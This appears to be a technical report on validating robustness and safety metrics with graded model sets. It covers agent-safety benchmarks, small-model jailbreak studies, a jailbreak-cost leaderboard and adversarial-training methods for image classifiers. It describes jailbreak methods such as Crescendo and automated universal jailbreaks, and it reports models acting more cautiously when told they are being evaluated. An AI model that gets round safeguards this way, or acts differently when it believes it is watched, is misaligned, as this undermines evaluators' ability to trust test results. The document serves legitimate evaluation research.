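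Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no benefit under natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a nearly linear relationship between rescaled accuracy on the original data and on shifted data. This held for several kinds of data, including satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the training time mostly moved models along the line. The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for one dataset of tissue images.

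Croce and colleagues saw a similar pattern among the RobustBench models. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on a newly collected test set and on images from another source, but they often had higher ordinary accuracy too.

When models lie close to the line, a metric can predict shifted accuracy well just by estimating ordinary accuracy. An evaluator can test the metric against effective robustness instead, but standard models vary little in effective robustness because the line was fitted to them.

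CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web, was well above the line. This showed that different training data could provide some of the missing spread. But in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) pointed out that ImageNet is not ordinary data for a model trained on something else. The advantage of CLIP-like models shrank when they controlled for accuracy on test sets matching each training source. Models above the line therefore give an evaluator some variation in robustness, but the amount depends on which test set is treated as ordinary, and these models also differ from the others in their training data.

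### Safety scores and capability

Similarly, a safety benchmark for language models may partly measure how capable a model is. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. They also tested the models' knowledge with MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

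In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model labels 571 records of agent behaviour as unsafe or benign. The correlation with capability depends heavily on the scoring method. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and benign records that a model labels correctly, has a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU across 20 models. Specificity, the share of benign records labelled benign, has a correlation of only 0.16.

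R-Judge's headline score, F1, can also be high for a model that labels every record unsafe. F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe records that a model catches, with precision, the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Such a model has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of records that are unsafe, here 52.7%. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can distinguish unsafe records from benign ones to some extent.

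The correlation of 0.71 is high enough to make a metric of capability look like a metric of safety. An evaluator can estimate how much association remains after adjusting for capability with a partial correlation. For a metric M, a safety score S and capability C, it is

$$r_{MS\cdot C}=\frac{r_{MS}-r_{MC}\,r_{SC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MC}^2)(1-r_{SC}^2)}}.$$

Balanced accuracy and MMLU correlate at 0.71. If a metric correlated at 0.60 with balanced accuracy and at 0.80 with MMLU, its partial correlation with balanced accuracy, controlling for MMLU, would be only 0.08. Almost all of the metric's apparent success could then come from capability.

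Greater capability can also lower a safety score. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, gives agents harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, but it labels only 4% of benign R-Judge records correctly, the lowest share. Its AgentHarm score alone does not distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

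Small sets of models gave misleading results in this study. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang, Han and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

Some safety tests also have a ceiling, the opposite of the floor for image classifiers. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes substantial ceiling effects in safety benchmarks. In the agent study, 11 of 22 models refused every request under one well-known jailbreak prompt, so that prompt could not distinguish between them. When the results were averaged over three prompts, no model was at the ceiling. The correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, adjusted for knowledge, was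 0.72 with the three prompts and 0.50 with the single prompt.

Matching models on capability would still leave other differences. After Wang, Han and colleagues adjusted safety ranks for knowledge in a larger set of models, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in a test of blackmail and leaking, and 57% in the jailbreak test. Developers differ in their training data, architectures and safety training, so a metric could separate their models by detecting any of these.

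### Small models that fail to follow the attack

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models with at most about 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 attack methods, one of which was simply asking the question. Average attack success rates ranged from 20% to 68%, which would be enough spread to test a metric if the models differed only in robustness.

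But the order of the models depends on the attack. Higher MMLU scores went with lower success for direct requests (a rank correlation of −0.71) and with higher success for Crescendo (0.54), an attack that starts with a harmless conversation and gradually steers it towards the harmful request. Two of the models illustrate the reversal:

| Model | Success of direct requests | Success of Crescendo |
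|---|---|---|
| MobiLlama-0.5B-Chat | 52.9% | 1.4% |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | 14.3% | 54.3% |

MobiLlama answers more than half of the harmful questions when asked directly, so Crescendo's low success rate against it is unlikely to come from caution. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the weaker models lose track of the attacker's request. As evidence, they found that the models most resistant to complex attacks also gave the least relevant answers. A metric that correctly measured willingness to refuse would therefore look wrong if it were checked only against Crescendo results.

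The study also compared Llama-3.2-3B with the Phi-3 Mini models. Llama was trained on about 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) and Phi-3 Mini on 3.3 trillion, yet the Phi-3 models were both safer and more capable. Careful selection of training text might explain this, but Wang, He and colleagues warn that the models also differ in architecture and in alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They call their wider analysis of model size, training data and post-training largely observational, since even models from one family can differ in ways their developers have not disclosed.

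### Today's models do differ widely

The case for using existing models is stronger for language models than for standard image classifiers, because some language models now differ greatly in robustness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models. The testers automatically combined known jailbreak techniques to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking.

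Developing a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every domain tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method would probably cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the figure for Grok 4.5. A gap that large could remain even if the measurements were off by a considerable amount.

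A metric that rates Grok 4.5 as harder to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 would clearly fail this test, but passing is much weaker evidence about a metric. The order of the two strongest models is unknown because $14,000 is only a lower bound for both. A score unrelated to robustness therefore has a 1 in 12 chance of ranking the four models consistently with the results. Each model also comes from a different developer, and the safeguards include filters and monitors outside the model. Outsiders cannot test metrics that need gradients on these models because they cannot obtain the weights.

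A much larger set is available in Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by independent researchers and staff at the UK AI Security Institute. It covers 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from research on human exams, estimates each model's ability together with the difficulty of each question. In the version used here, the probability that model m gives the response rewarded by question j is

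$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}},$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates models. When θ equals b, the probability is one half.

The models differ enough for short tests to tell them apart. The 134 models with complete scores form 8,911 pairs, and a 40-question test could distinguish the models in 99.5% of these pairs on at least one benchmark. With 134 independent models, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.24. But the models are not fully independent, because many belong to the same families. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 36 of the 192 models.

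Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that the benchmarks measure more than one kind of safety. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, while three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but cautioned that the names only summarise statistical patterns and that the data do not clearly show whether there are two factors or three. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test harmful requests, correlate at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless questions that look dangerous. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so a metric that tracked general reluctance to answer would do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

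These scores also don't directly measure robustness to a determined attacker, because each model answered each question only once and no attacker adapted the questions to the model. They are better suited to testing whether a metric predicts refusal than whether it predicts how much effort a jailbreak takes.

Whether the observed variation is good enough depends on what the metric is for. If a company wants a quick way to choose among models already on the market, a correlation across those models is relevant, even if the metric works by detecting capability or the developer's style. The correlation may disappear when new models arrive, so the company would need to recheck it regularly. If a developer wants to know whether a change in training has made a model safer, the same correlation is much weaker evidence, because the change may affect safety without affecting the traits the metric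 detects.

Statistical adjustment helps only with traits that someone has measured, and it requires many models. The agent study had about 19 models for its adjusted comparisons, so it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was about 0.62 or more. Comparing models from the same developer removes some differences but leaves even fewer models in each group.

Changing one model deliberately gives clearer evidence about causes. In one experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. When the instruction applied to every question, the models' estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69. For a question with a = 1, a rise of that size takes the probability of refusal from 50% to 84%. The weights stayed the same, so differences in architecture or training data cannot explain the rise.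 However, extra caution on these questions does not necessarily make a model harder to jailbreak.

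## Setting the level through adversarial training

Adversarial training lets an evaluator directly control how robust an image classifier becomes. During training, an attack alters each image to raise the model's loss, and the model learns from the altered image. Several training settings change the final robustness, some much more predictably than others, and all of them have other effects.

### The objective and one training step

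The standard form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss under the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\right)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

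For CIFAR-10, one training step takes a batch of perhaps 128 images and moves each image to a random point within the budget. It then runs PGD, which changes the images but not the weights. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 with a budget of ε = 8/255. Finally, the training step computes the loss on the attacked images with their true labels and adjusts the weights to lower it. The next batch needs a new attack because the network has changed.

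Classifier A from the first section illustrates the effect. It computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, so its output for the input (3, 2) is s = 14. Suppose the correct class is positive and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 2 moves the input to (1, 0), where s = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, an update on this altered input adds 0.05 to the first weight and to the constant, so the classifier becomes 3.05x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.95. The ℓ∞ distance from (3, 2) to the decision boundary rises from 2 to 14.2/7.05, or 2.014. An update on the unaltered input would have changed each weight by less than a millionth, because the loss there is almost zero.

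The weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, even though changing the weights would change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were very similar, which suggests that a single run does about as well as an attack of this kind can.

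Their wide ResNet classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. With standard training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of the unaltered images correctly.

### The training budget

The most direct way to set the level is to change the training budget ε. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained 13 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, with budgets from 0 to 12/255, and seven WideResNets. The table shows their accuracy in per cent under 20-step PGD, with all budgets in units of 1/255.

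| Training ε | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attack at 2 | ResNet-18, attack at 8 | WideResNet, attack at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.58 | 18.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 88.79 | 77.85 | 19.37 | 22.08 |
| 4 | 88.09 | 79.08 | 36.20 | 41.20 |
| 6 | 86.35 | 77.77 | 44.29 | 49.83 |
| 8 | 84.63 | 76.69 | 48.77 | 53.72 |
| 10 | 83.32 | 74.13 | 51.08 | 55.81 |
| 12 | 83.50 | 71.01 | 52.53 | 54.67 |

ResNet-18's robust accuracy against the attack at 8/255 rises with every increase in ε, including at the odd values left out of the table, but the gains shrink quickly. Raising ε from 0 to 2/255 adds 19 points, while raising it from 10/255 to 12/255 adds 1.5. For the WideResNet, that last increase slightly lowers robust accuracy.

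Robust accuracy against the weaker attack, at 2/255, peaks at a training budget of 4/255 and then falls. The nine ResNet-18 models with training budgets from 4/255 to 12/255 rank in exactly opposite orders under the two attacks (a rank correlation of −1), so a metric that ranked them correctly for one attack budget would rank them in reverse for the other.

Sridhar and colleagues advise developers to train for a somewhat stronger attack than they expect, because the best training budget was consistently larger than the attack's budget (4/255 for an attack at 2/255, and 8/255 for an attack at 4/255).

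Robustness to natural changes follows another pattern, rising and then falling as ε increases. Average accuracy on images with noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions was 66.0% for the standard ResNet-18, 81.97% at ε = 2/255 and 69.37% at ε = 12/255.

The standard model is the weak point of this series. Its clean accuracy is 85.58%, far below the 94.78% of the standard model on RobustBench. Sridhar and colleagues trained it with a different batch size and for only 50 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 200 for the others. Differences between it and the other models may therefore come from these training settings as well as from ε.

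Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, released a larger series, made to study whether robust models are good starting points for learning other tasks. They used the same optimiser, the same 90 epochs and three attack steps throughout. The budgets cover nine ℓ2 values from 0.01 to 5 and five ℓ∞ values from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Clean accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, falls as the ℓ2 budget grows:

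| Training ε (ℓ2) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, four times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.79 | 75.80 | 77.91 |
| 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.77 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 76.52 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 69.67 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 65.20 |

Raising ε from 0 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about 24 points for ResNet-18 and about 13 points for the widest network. Because the drop depends on the architecture, models trained at different ε can have similar clean accuracy. The standard ResNet-18, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 1 and the widest network trained at ε = 3 are all at about 70%. A metric that merely tracks clean accuracy would give these three models similar scores, whatever their robustness. Because the models differ in size, an evaluator would also need comparisons within one architecture, and would still have to measure each model's robust accuracy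 at the same perturbation budget.

### Weighting clean against adversarial loss

An evaluator can also keep ε fixed and change how much the attacked images count. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the loss for one image is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L\left(f_\theta(x),y\right)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\right).$$

Standard training corresponds to λ = 0 and the objective of Mądry and colleagues to λ = 1. If training always found the exact minimum, raising λ could never increase the adversarial loss on the training set. Any change that raises adversarial loss but reduces clean loss enough to lower the weighted total at a high λ would lower it even more at a low λ, so the low-λ model would already include that change. Real training finds only an approximate minimum, and robust accuracy on test images can move differently from the training loss, so each model's robustness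 still has to be measured. Clean accuracy usually falls as λ rises. A single network can also take λ as an input, so its user can choose the level after training.

TRADES, the method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, replaces the adversarial loss with a penalty on changes in the prediction:

$$L\left(f_\theta(x),y\right)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\right).$$

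KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second rewards consistent answers under attack and does not use the label. The divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives the attack no direction. TRADES therefore starts the attack from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

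The method splits the robust error into the share of images that the model misclassifies without an attack and the share that it classifies correctly but that lies within ε of the decision boundary. Raising β puts more weight on reducing the second share.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β, which they write as 1/λ (their λ is not the weight above), with ε = 0.031, or almost exactly 8/255. These are five of the ten:

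| β | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.53 ± 1.17% | 91.31% |
| 0.2 | 37.71 ± 0.67% | 89.56% |
| 1 | 44.68 ± 0.31% | 87.01% |
| 3 | 49.67 ± 0.32% | 83.82% |
| 5 | 50.64 ± 0.33% | 81.72% |

Robust accuracy rises with every increase in β across the ten values. Nearly half of the total rise comes between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, while the gap between β = 4 and β = 5 is only 0.39 points, about the size of the reported uncertainty. Clean accuracy falls with every increase, so "100% minus clean accuracy" would have a perfect rank correlation with robustness on this series. On MNIST, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. That series would make it easier to rule out clean accuracy as the explanation for a metric's correlation with robustness, but its models span a narrow range of robustness.

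*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes TRADES models that look more robust than they are. PGD results like those in the table should therefore be confirmed with a stronger attack.

### Attack steps and catastrophic overfitting

More attack steps find more harmful changes within the same budget, so training with them should produce a more robust model. But each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute as standard training.

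The number of attack steps used in training is nevertheless a poor way to set a level, because methods with the same number can differ widely in robustness. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) compared several methods that use only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Under a 10-step PGD attack on test images, one method reached 48.17% accuracy, another reached 52.81%, and a third fell to zero after about 70 epochs. Full PGD training reached 53.33%, but took three times as long as the method that reached 52.81%.

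*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this sudden fall to zero catastrophic overfitting. The term described FGSM training in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a run at ε = 8/255 collapsed around epoch 13. Its accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same time, so testing only with FGSM would have shown a large improvement.

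This can happen because FGSM tries only one changed version of each image. The network can learn to have a low loss at that point while the loss remains high elsewhere within the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found an early sign of the collapse. The attack step, which is meant to raise the loss, began to lower the loss on a few training images shortly before the collapse occurred.

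Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training worked reasonably well at small budgets, where the loss is often nearly linear across the permitted region, but failed at large ones. A series trained with FGSM could therefore have sound lower levels and a top level with no robustness.

An evaluator can detect the collapse by running multi-step PGD on a small batch throughout training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) does this on validation images and, when accuracy under this attack drops sharply, switches to 10-step PGD training for a few batches to let the network recover. *SORA* (2026) lists other remedies, including random starting points and step sizes that adapt during training. Random starts do not remove the need to check, because the method that collapsed after epoch 70 already used them.

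### The stopping point and robust overfitting

With standard training, developers can usually train for as long as they like without harming test accuracy. With adversarial training they often cannot, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed. In their CIFAR-10 run at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy reached 56.8% soon after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and had fallen to 48.6% by the end. Meanwhile the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried:

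| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

It also affects TRADES, whose robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% in their experiment. The decline is gradual, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that both occur because the network forgets features that several classes share.

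Robust overfitting can put a graded series of models in the wrong order. In the ResNet-18 series of Sridhar and colleagues, only 4.5 points of robust accuracy separate the models trained at 6/255 and 8/255. If an evaluator took the 6/255 model from its best epoch and the 8/255 model from its last, an 8-point loss from overfitting could reverse their order. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and choosing every model's checkpoint by the same rule. Rice and colleagues chose their best checkpoints on the test set, so their best figures are slightly too high.

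Saved checkpoints can also serve as extra models without further training. Robust test accuracy rises and then falls during training, so a checkpoint from before the peak may have the same robust accuracy as one from after it. The later checkpoint will have a lower loss on attacked training images, so a metric computed on training data may wrongly score it as more robust.

### Data, model size and pretraining

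More data helps little unless the network is large enough to use it. MAIR's *Improve and Evaluate Robustness*, the documentation of a software package for adversarial training, compares CIFAR-10 models trained with and without extra data. With PGD training, extra data raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.80% to 51.14% for ResNet-18, but from 54.3% to 58.14% for a WideResNet. With TRADES, ResNet-18 did slightly worse when given the extra data. All of these runs also perturbed the weights during training, which improves robustness.

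At the largest scale, Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory measured in 2024 how robust accuracy depends on model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from about 70% for earlier methods. They also beat the earlier record with a network a third of the size, trained on three times as much data. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed their WideResNet-94-16 first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. For ImageNet, where ℓ∞ budgets are usually 4/255, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a model with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy.

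The fitted equations predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much compute developers add. One possible reason is that an attack can change what people see in an image, so that the original label no longer fits. In a study with human participants, this happened with about 10% of the attacked images, so a model marked wrong on one of them may have given the same answer as a person.

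Raising ε tends to increase robustness and lower clean accuracy, while scaling up probably raises both. The most robust models on RobustBench, most of which trained on millions of synthetic images, also have high clean accuracy. A graded set that varies both ε and the amount of data could therefore weaken the link between clean and robust accuracy. But the extra levels take a lot of compute to train, and a metric might respond to the size of the network or to the synthetic images instead of robustness.

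Robust fine-tuning takes less compute because developers start from a network already trained on a large dataset and apply adversarial training for a shorter time. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks, two loss functions and three fine-tuning procedures on six small datasets. TRADES did better overall than plain adversarial training, and updating all the weights for 50 epochs did better than updating only the last layer or stopping after five epochs. Networks that had already had adversarial training did best when compute for fine-tuning was scarce, while convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best overall. For a graded series, the evaluator should start every level from the same pretrained network, since the starting point affects robustness.

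### Falling clean accuracy and other norms

*VanillaBench* compared robust models with standard models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models had substantially lower clean accuracy, so differences in architecture alone do not explain the loss.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which robustness can't be gained without losing clean accuracy. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but its robust accuracy is 0% because an attacker can always move an input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always outputs the same label has 50% accuracy, with or without an attack. The example shows why the classifier with the best clean accuracy can be the least robust, although real images are not arranged this badly.

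The constant answer also occurs in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes assigned every image to the same class. One WideResNet in MAIR's results scores exactly 10.00% under both PGD and AutoAttack, the same score a constant answer would get on a test set with ten equally common classes. Checking clean accuracy and the distribution of predicted classes reveals such a model.

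Robustness may also be confined to the norm used in training. On CIFAR-10, a common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 127 steps out of 255, while training against an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 never changes a value by more than 8 steps. The largest ℓ2 budget that fits inside that ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Some robustness to larger ℓ2 attacks may still carry over, as Mądry and colleagues found for their MNIST network, but an evaluator has to measure it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, runs attacks in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms for this reason.

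### A five-level CIFAR-10 series

An evaluator can build a graded set with training budgets of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 (in units of 1/255) as follows.

1. Use the same recipe at every level: for example ResNet-18 with ten PGD steps of size ε/4, from a random start. Ten such steps can cover a distance of 2.5ε, enough to cross the permitted region from one side to the other. At ε = 0 the attack changes nothing, so the standard model gets the same schedule as the rest.
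2. Train three seeds at each level, which makes 15 runs. Set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and, after each epoch, measure accuracy on them under 10-step PGD at the model's own training budget. Keep the best checkpoint. For the standard models, this rule selects the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy.
3. Measure every model with AutoAttack on the 10,000 test images, at 8/255 and again at 2/255. Judging by the PGD results of Sridhar and colleagues, the levels at 8/255 should be roughly 0%, 19%, 36%, 44% and 49%, and AutoAttack will probably lower the upper ones by a few points.
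4. Compare the gaps between levels with the differences between seeds and the sampling error, which is 0.5 points for an accuracy near 50%. If two levels overlap, change their budgets. For evenly spaced levels of about 0%, 12%, 24%, 36% and 48%, the same results suggest training budgets of 0, 1.4, 2.5, 4 and 7.6.
5. Compare accuracy under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. A model that does well under FGSM and fails under PGD has suffered catastrophic overfitting, and an unusually large drop from PGD to AutoAttack suggests gradient masking.
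6. Repeat the measurement with an ℓ2 attack at 0.5. If the order changes, the set can test only metrics of ℓ∞ robustness.
7. Add standard models whose training stopped early, at clean accuracies of about 85% and 88%, to match the adversarially trained ones.

PGD alone is not enough for the third step. In MAIR's results for ResNet-18, a variant of adversarial training called MART scores 54.73% under 10-step PGD, ahead of TRADES at 53.47% and plain adversarial training at 52.73%. Under AutoAttack, MART comes last at 47.51%, behind TRADES at 49.45% and plain adversarial training at 48.67%.

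TRADES can serve as the second training method that a graded set needs. The published ResNet-18 results suggest which settings to try:

| PGD training (Sridhar and colleagues) | TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| ε = 4/255: 36.2% robust, 88.1% clean | β = 0.2: 37.7% robust, 89.6% clean |
| ε = 6/255: 44.3% robust, 86.4% clean | β = 0.8: 44.2% robust, 87.1% clean |
| ε = 8/255: 48.8% robust, 84.6% clean | β = 2: 48.2% robust, 85.2% clean |

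The two studies used different schedules, so the evaluator should expect to adjust β after a first run.

With ten attack steps, one adversarial run takes about as much compute as 11 standard runs. Training one seed at all five levels therefore takes as much as 1 + 4 × 11 = 45 standard runs, and three seeds take 135. If a standard run of 200 epochs takes half an hour on one GPU, the series takes about 68 GPU-hours, and checking the held-out images after every epoch adds roughly a tenth. Three TRADES levels with three seeds each would add about 50 GPU-hours. Robust accuracy usually peaks soon after the first drop in the learning rate, so if that drop comes at epoch 100, ending every run about ten epochs later would reduce training compute by about 45%.

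Testing can be shortened too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and only some of AutoAttack's components, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. Using 2,500 images doubles the sampling error to 1 point when accuracy is near 50%, but that is still small compared with the expected gap of 4 to 5 points between the top two levels.

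## Getting many levels from one or two trained models

Training a separate network for each robustness level takes a lot of compute. One seed of the five-level CIFAR-10 series takes about as much as 45 standard training runs. An evaluator can instead train one network with adjustable robustness, or combine the weights or outputs of a standard network and a robust one. Either approach gives as many levels as the evaluator wants, but the resulting models are closely related, which limits what the evaluator can learn about a metric from them.

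### One network with adjustable robustness

The weight λ that adversarial training gives to attacked images normally stays fixed for the whole run. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, made it an input to the network. Each training step does the following:

1. Draw a batch of images and, for each image, a value of λ from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
2. Convert each λ into a vector of 128 numbers and feed it to the network.
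3. Attack each image with seven PGD steps at ε = 8/255, against the network as it behaves at that λ.
4. Compute the clean and adversarial losses, weight them by the image's own λ, and update the shared weights.

After training, the user chooses λ and the weights stay as they are.

The network responds to λ through feature-wise modulation. Inside an image classifier, each layer produces a set of channels, which are grids of numbers showing where some feature appears. For a channel h, a modulation layer computes

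$$\gamma(\lambda)\,h+\beta(\lambda),$$

where two small networks, trained along with the rest, calculate γ and β from λ. A γ near zero switches a channel off, so the classifier can rely on different features at different settings.

This was not enough by itself. Networks like these contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using its mean and variance over the training images. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained separate networks at different λ, these statistics were similar for all non-zero values but very different at λ = 0, even compared with λ = 0.1. In an adjustable network with a single set of batch normalisation layers, changing the λ input had little effect. On SVHN, robust accuracy stayed between 61.81% and 62.62% as λ went from 0.1 to 1. The researchers therefore gave the network two sets, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values.

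With both sets, a single SVHN network ranged from 62.16% robust and 94.43% clean accuracy to 37.32% robust and 97.07% clean accuracy. These results were close to those of separately trained networks, and sometimes better. Values of λ not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.5, worked about as well. The tests used PGD, FGSM and a version of FGSM with momentum. All three attacks follow the gradient, so an evaluator should repeat the measurements with AutoAttack.

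With seven attack steps, training one adjustable network takes about as much compute as nine standard runs, while training a separate network at each of the six values of λ would take about as much as 45. The nine consist of seven for the attack, one for learning from the attacked images and one for learning from the clean ones.

### The sparse-mixture successor

The modulation layers and the networks that control them add weights and computation. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) removes them with a method called SMART. The network has one path for clean images and one for attacked images. Both paths use all the weights in the early layers. In the later layers, each path uses half the weights, and a quarter of the weights belong to both paths. The path for attacked images also adds random noise to its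 weights. Training uses only λ = 0 and λ = 1, and the user gets intermediate levels by scaling the noise in proportion to λ.

Kundu and colleagues compared SMART on CIFAR-10 with Once-for-All Adversarial Training (OAT), with FLOAT, an earlier method that also adds noise to the weights, and with separately trained networks. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column gives the number of non-zero weights relative to one ordinary ResNet34.

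| Method | Clean, λ = 0 | Robust, λ = 0 | Clean, λ = 1 | Robust, λ = 1 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 94.81 | 0.84 | 87.43 | 55.72 | 1 per level |
| OAT | 92.82 | 21.72 | 88.15 | 53.67 | 1.47 |
| FLOAT | 95.22 | 21.97 | 89.01 | 56.31 | 1 |
| SMART | 95.26 | 19.36 | 89.04 | 57.84 | 0.54 |

SMART stores just over a third as many weights as OAT. It needs about 11 million extra additions per image, roughly half as many as FLOAT. OAT needs 15 million extra multiply-and-add operations per image.

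The second column matters more for testing metrics. At λ = 0, a separately trained network has almost no robustness, but all three adjustable networks keep about 20% robust accuracy. This is good for a developer but leaves an evaluator without a fragile model. Weight sharing is the likely cause. When Kundu and colleagues gave the two paths separate weights in every layer, robust accuracy at λ = 0 was only 1.18%, although that network also performed badly at λ = 1.

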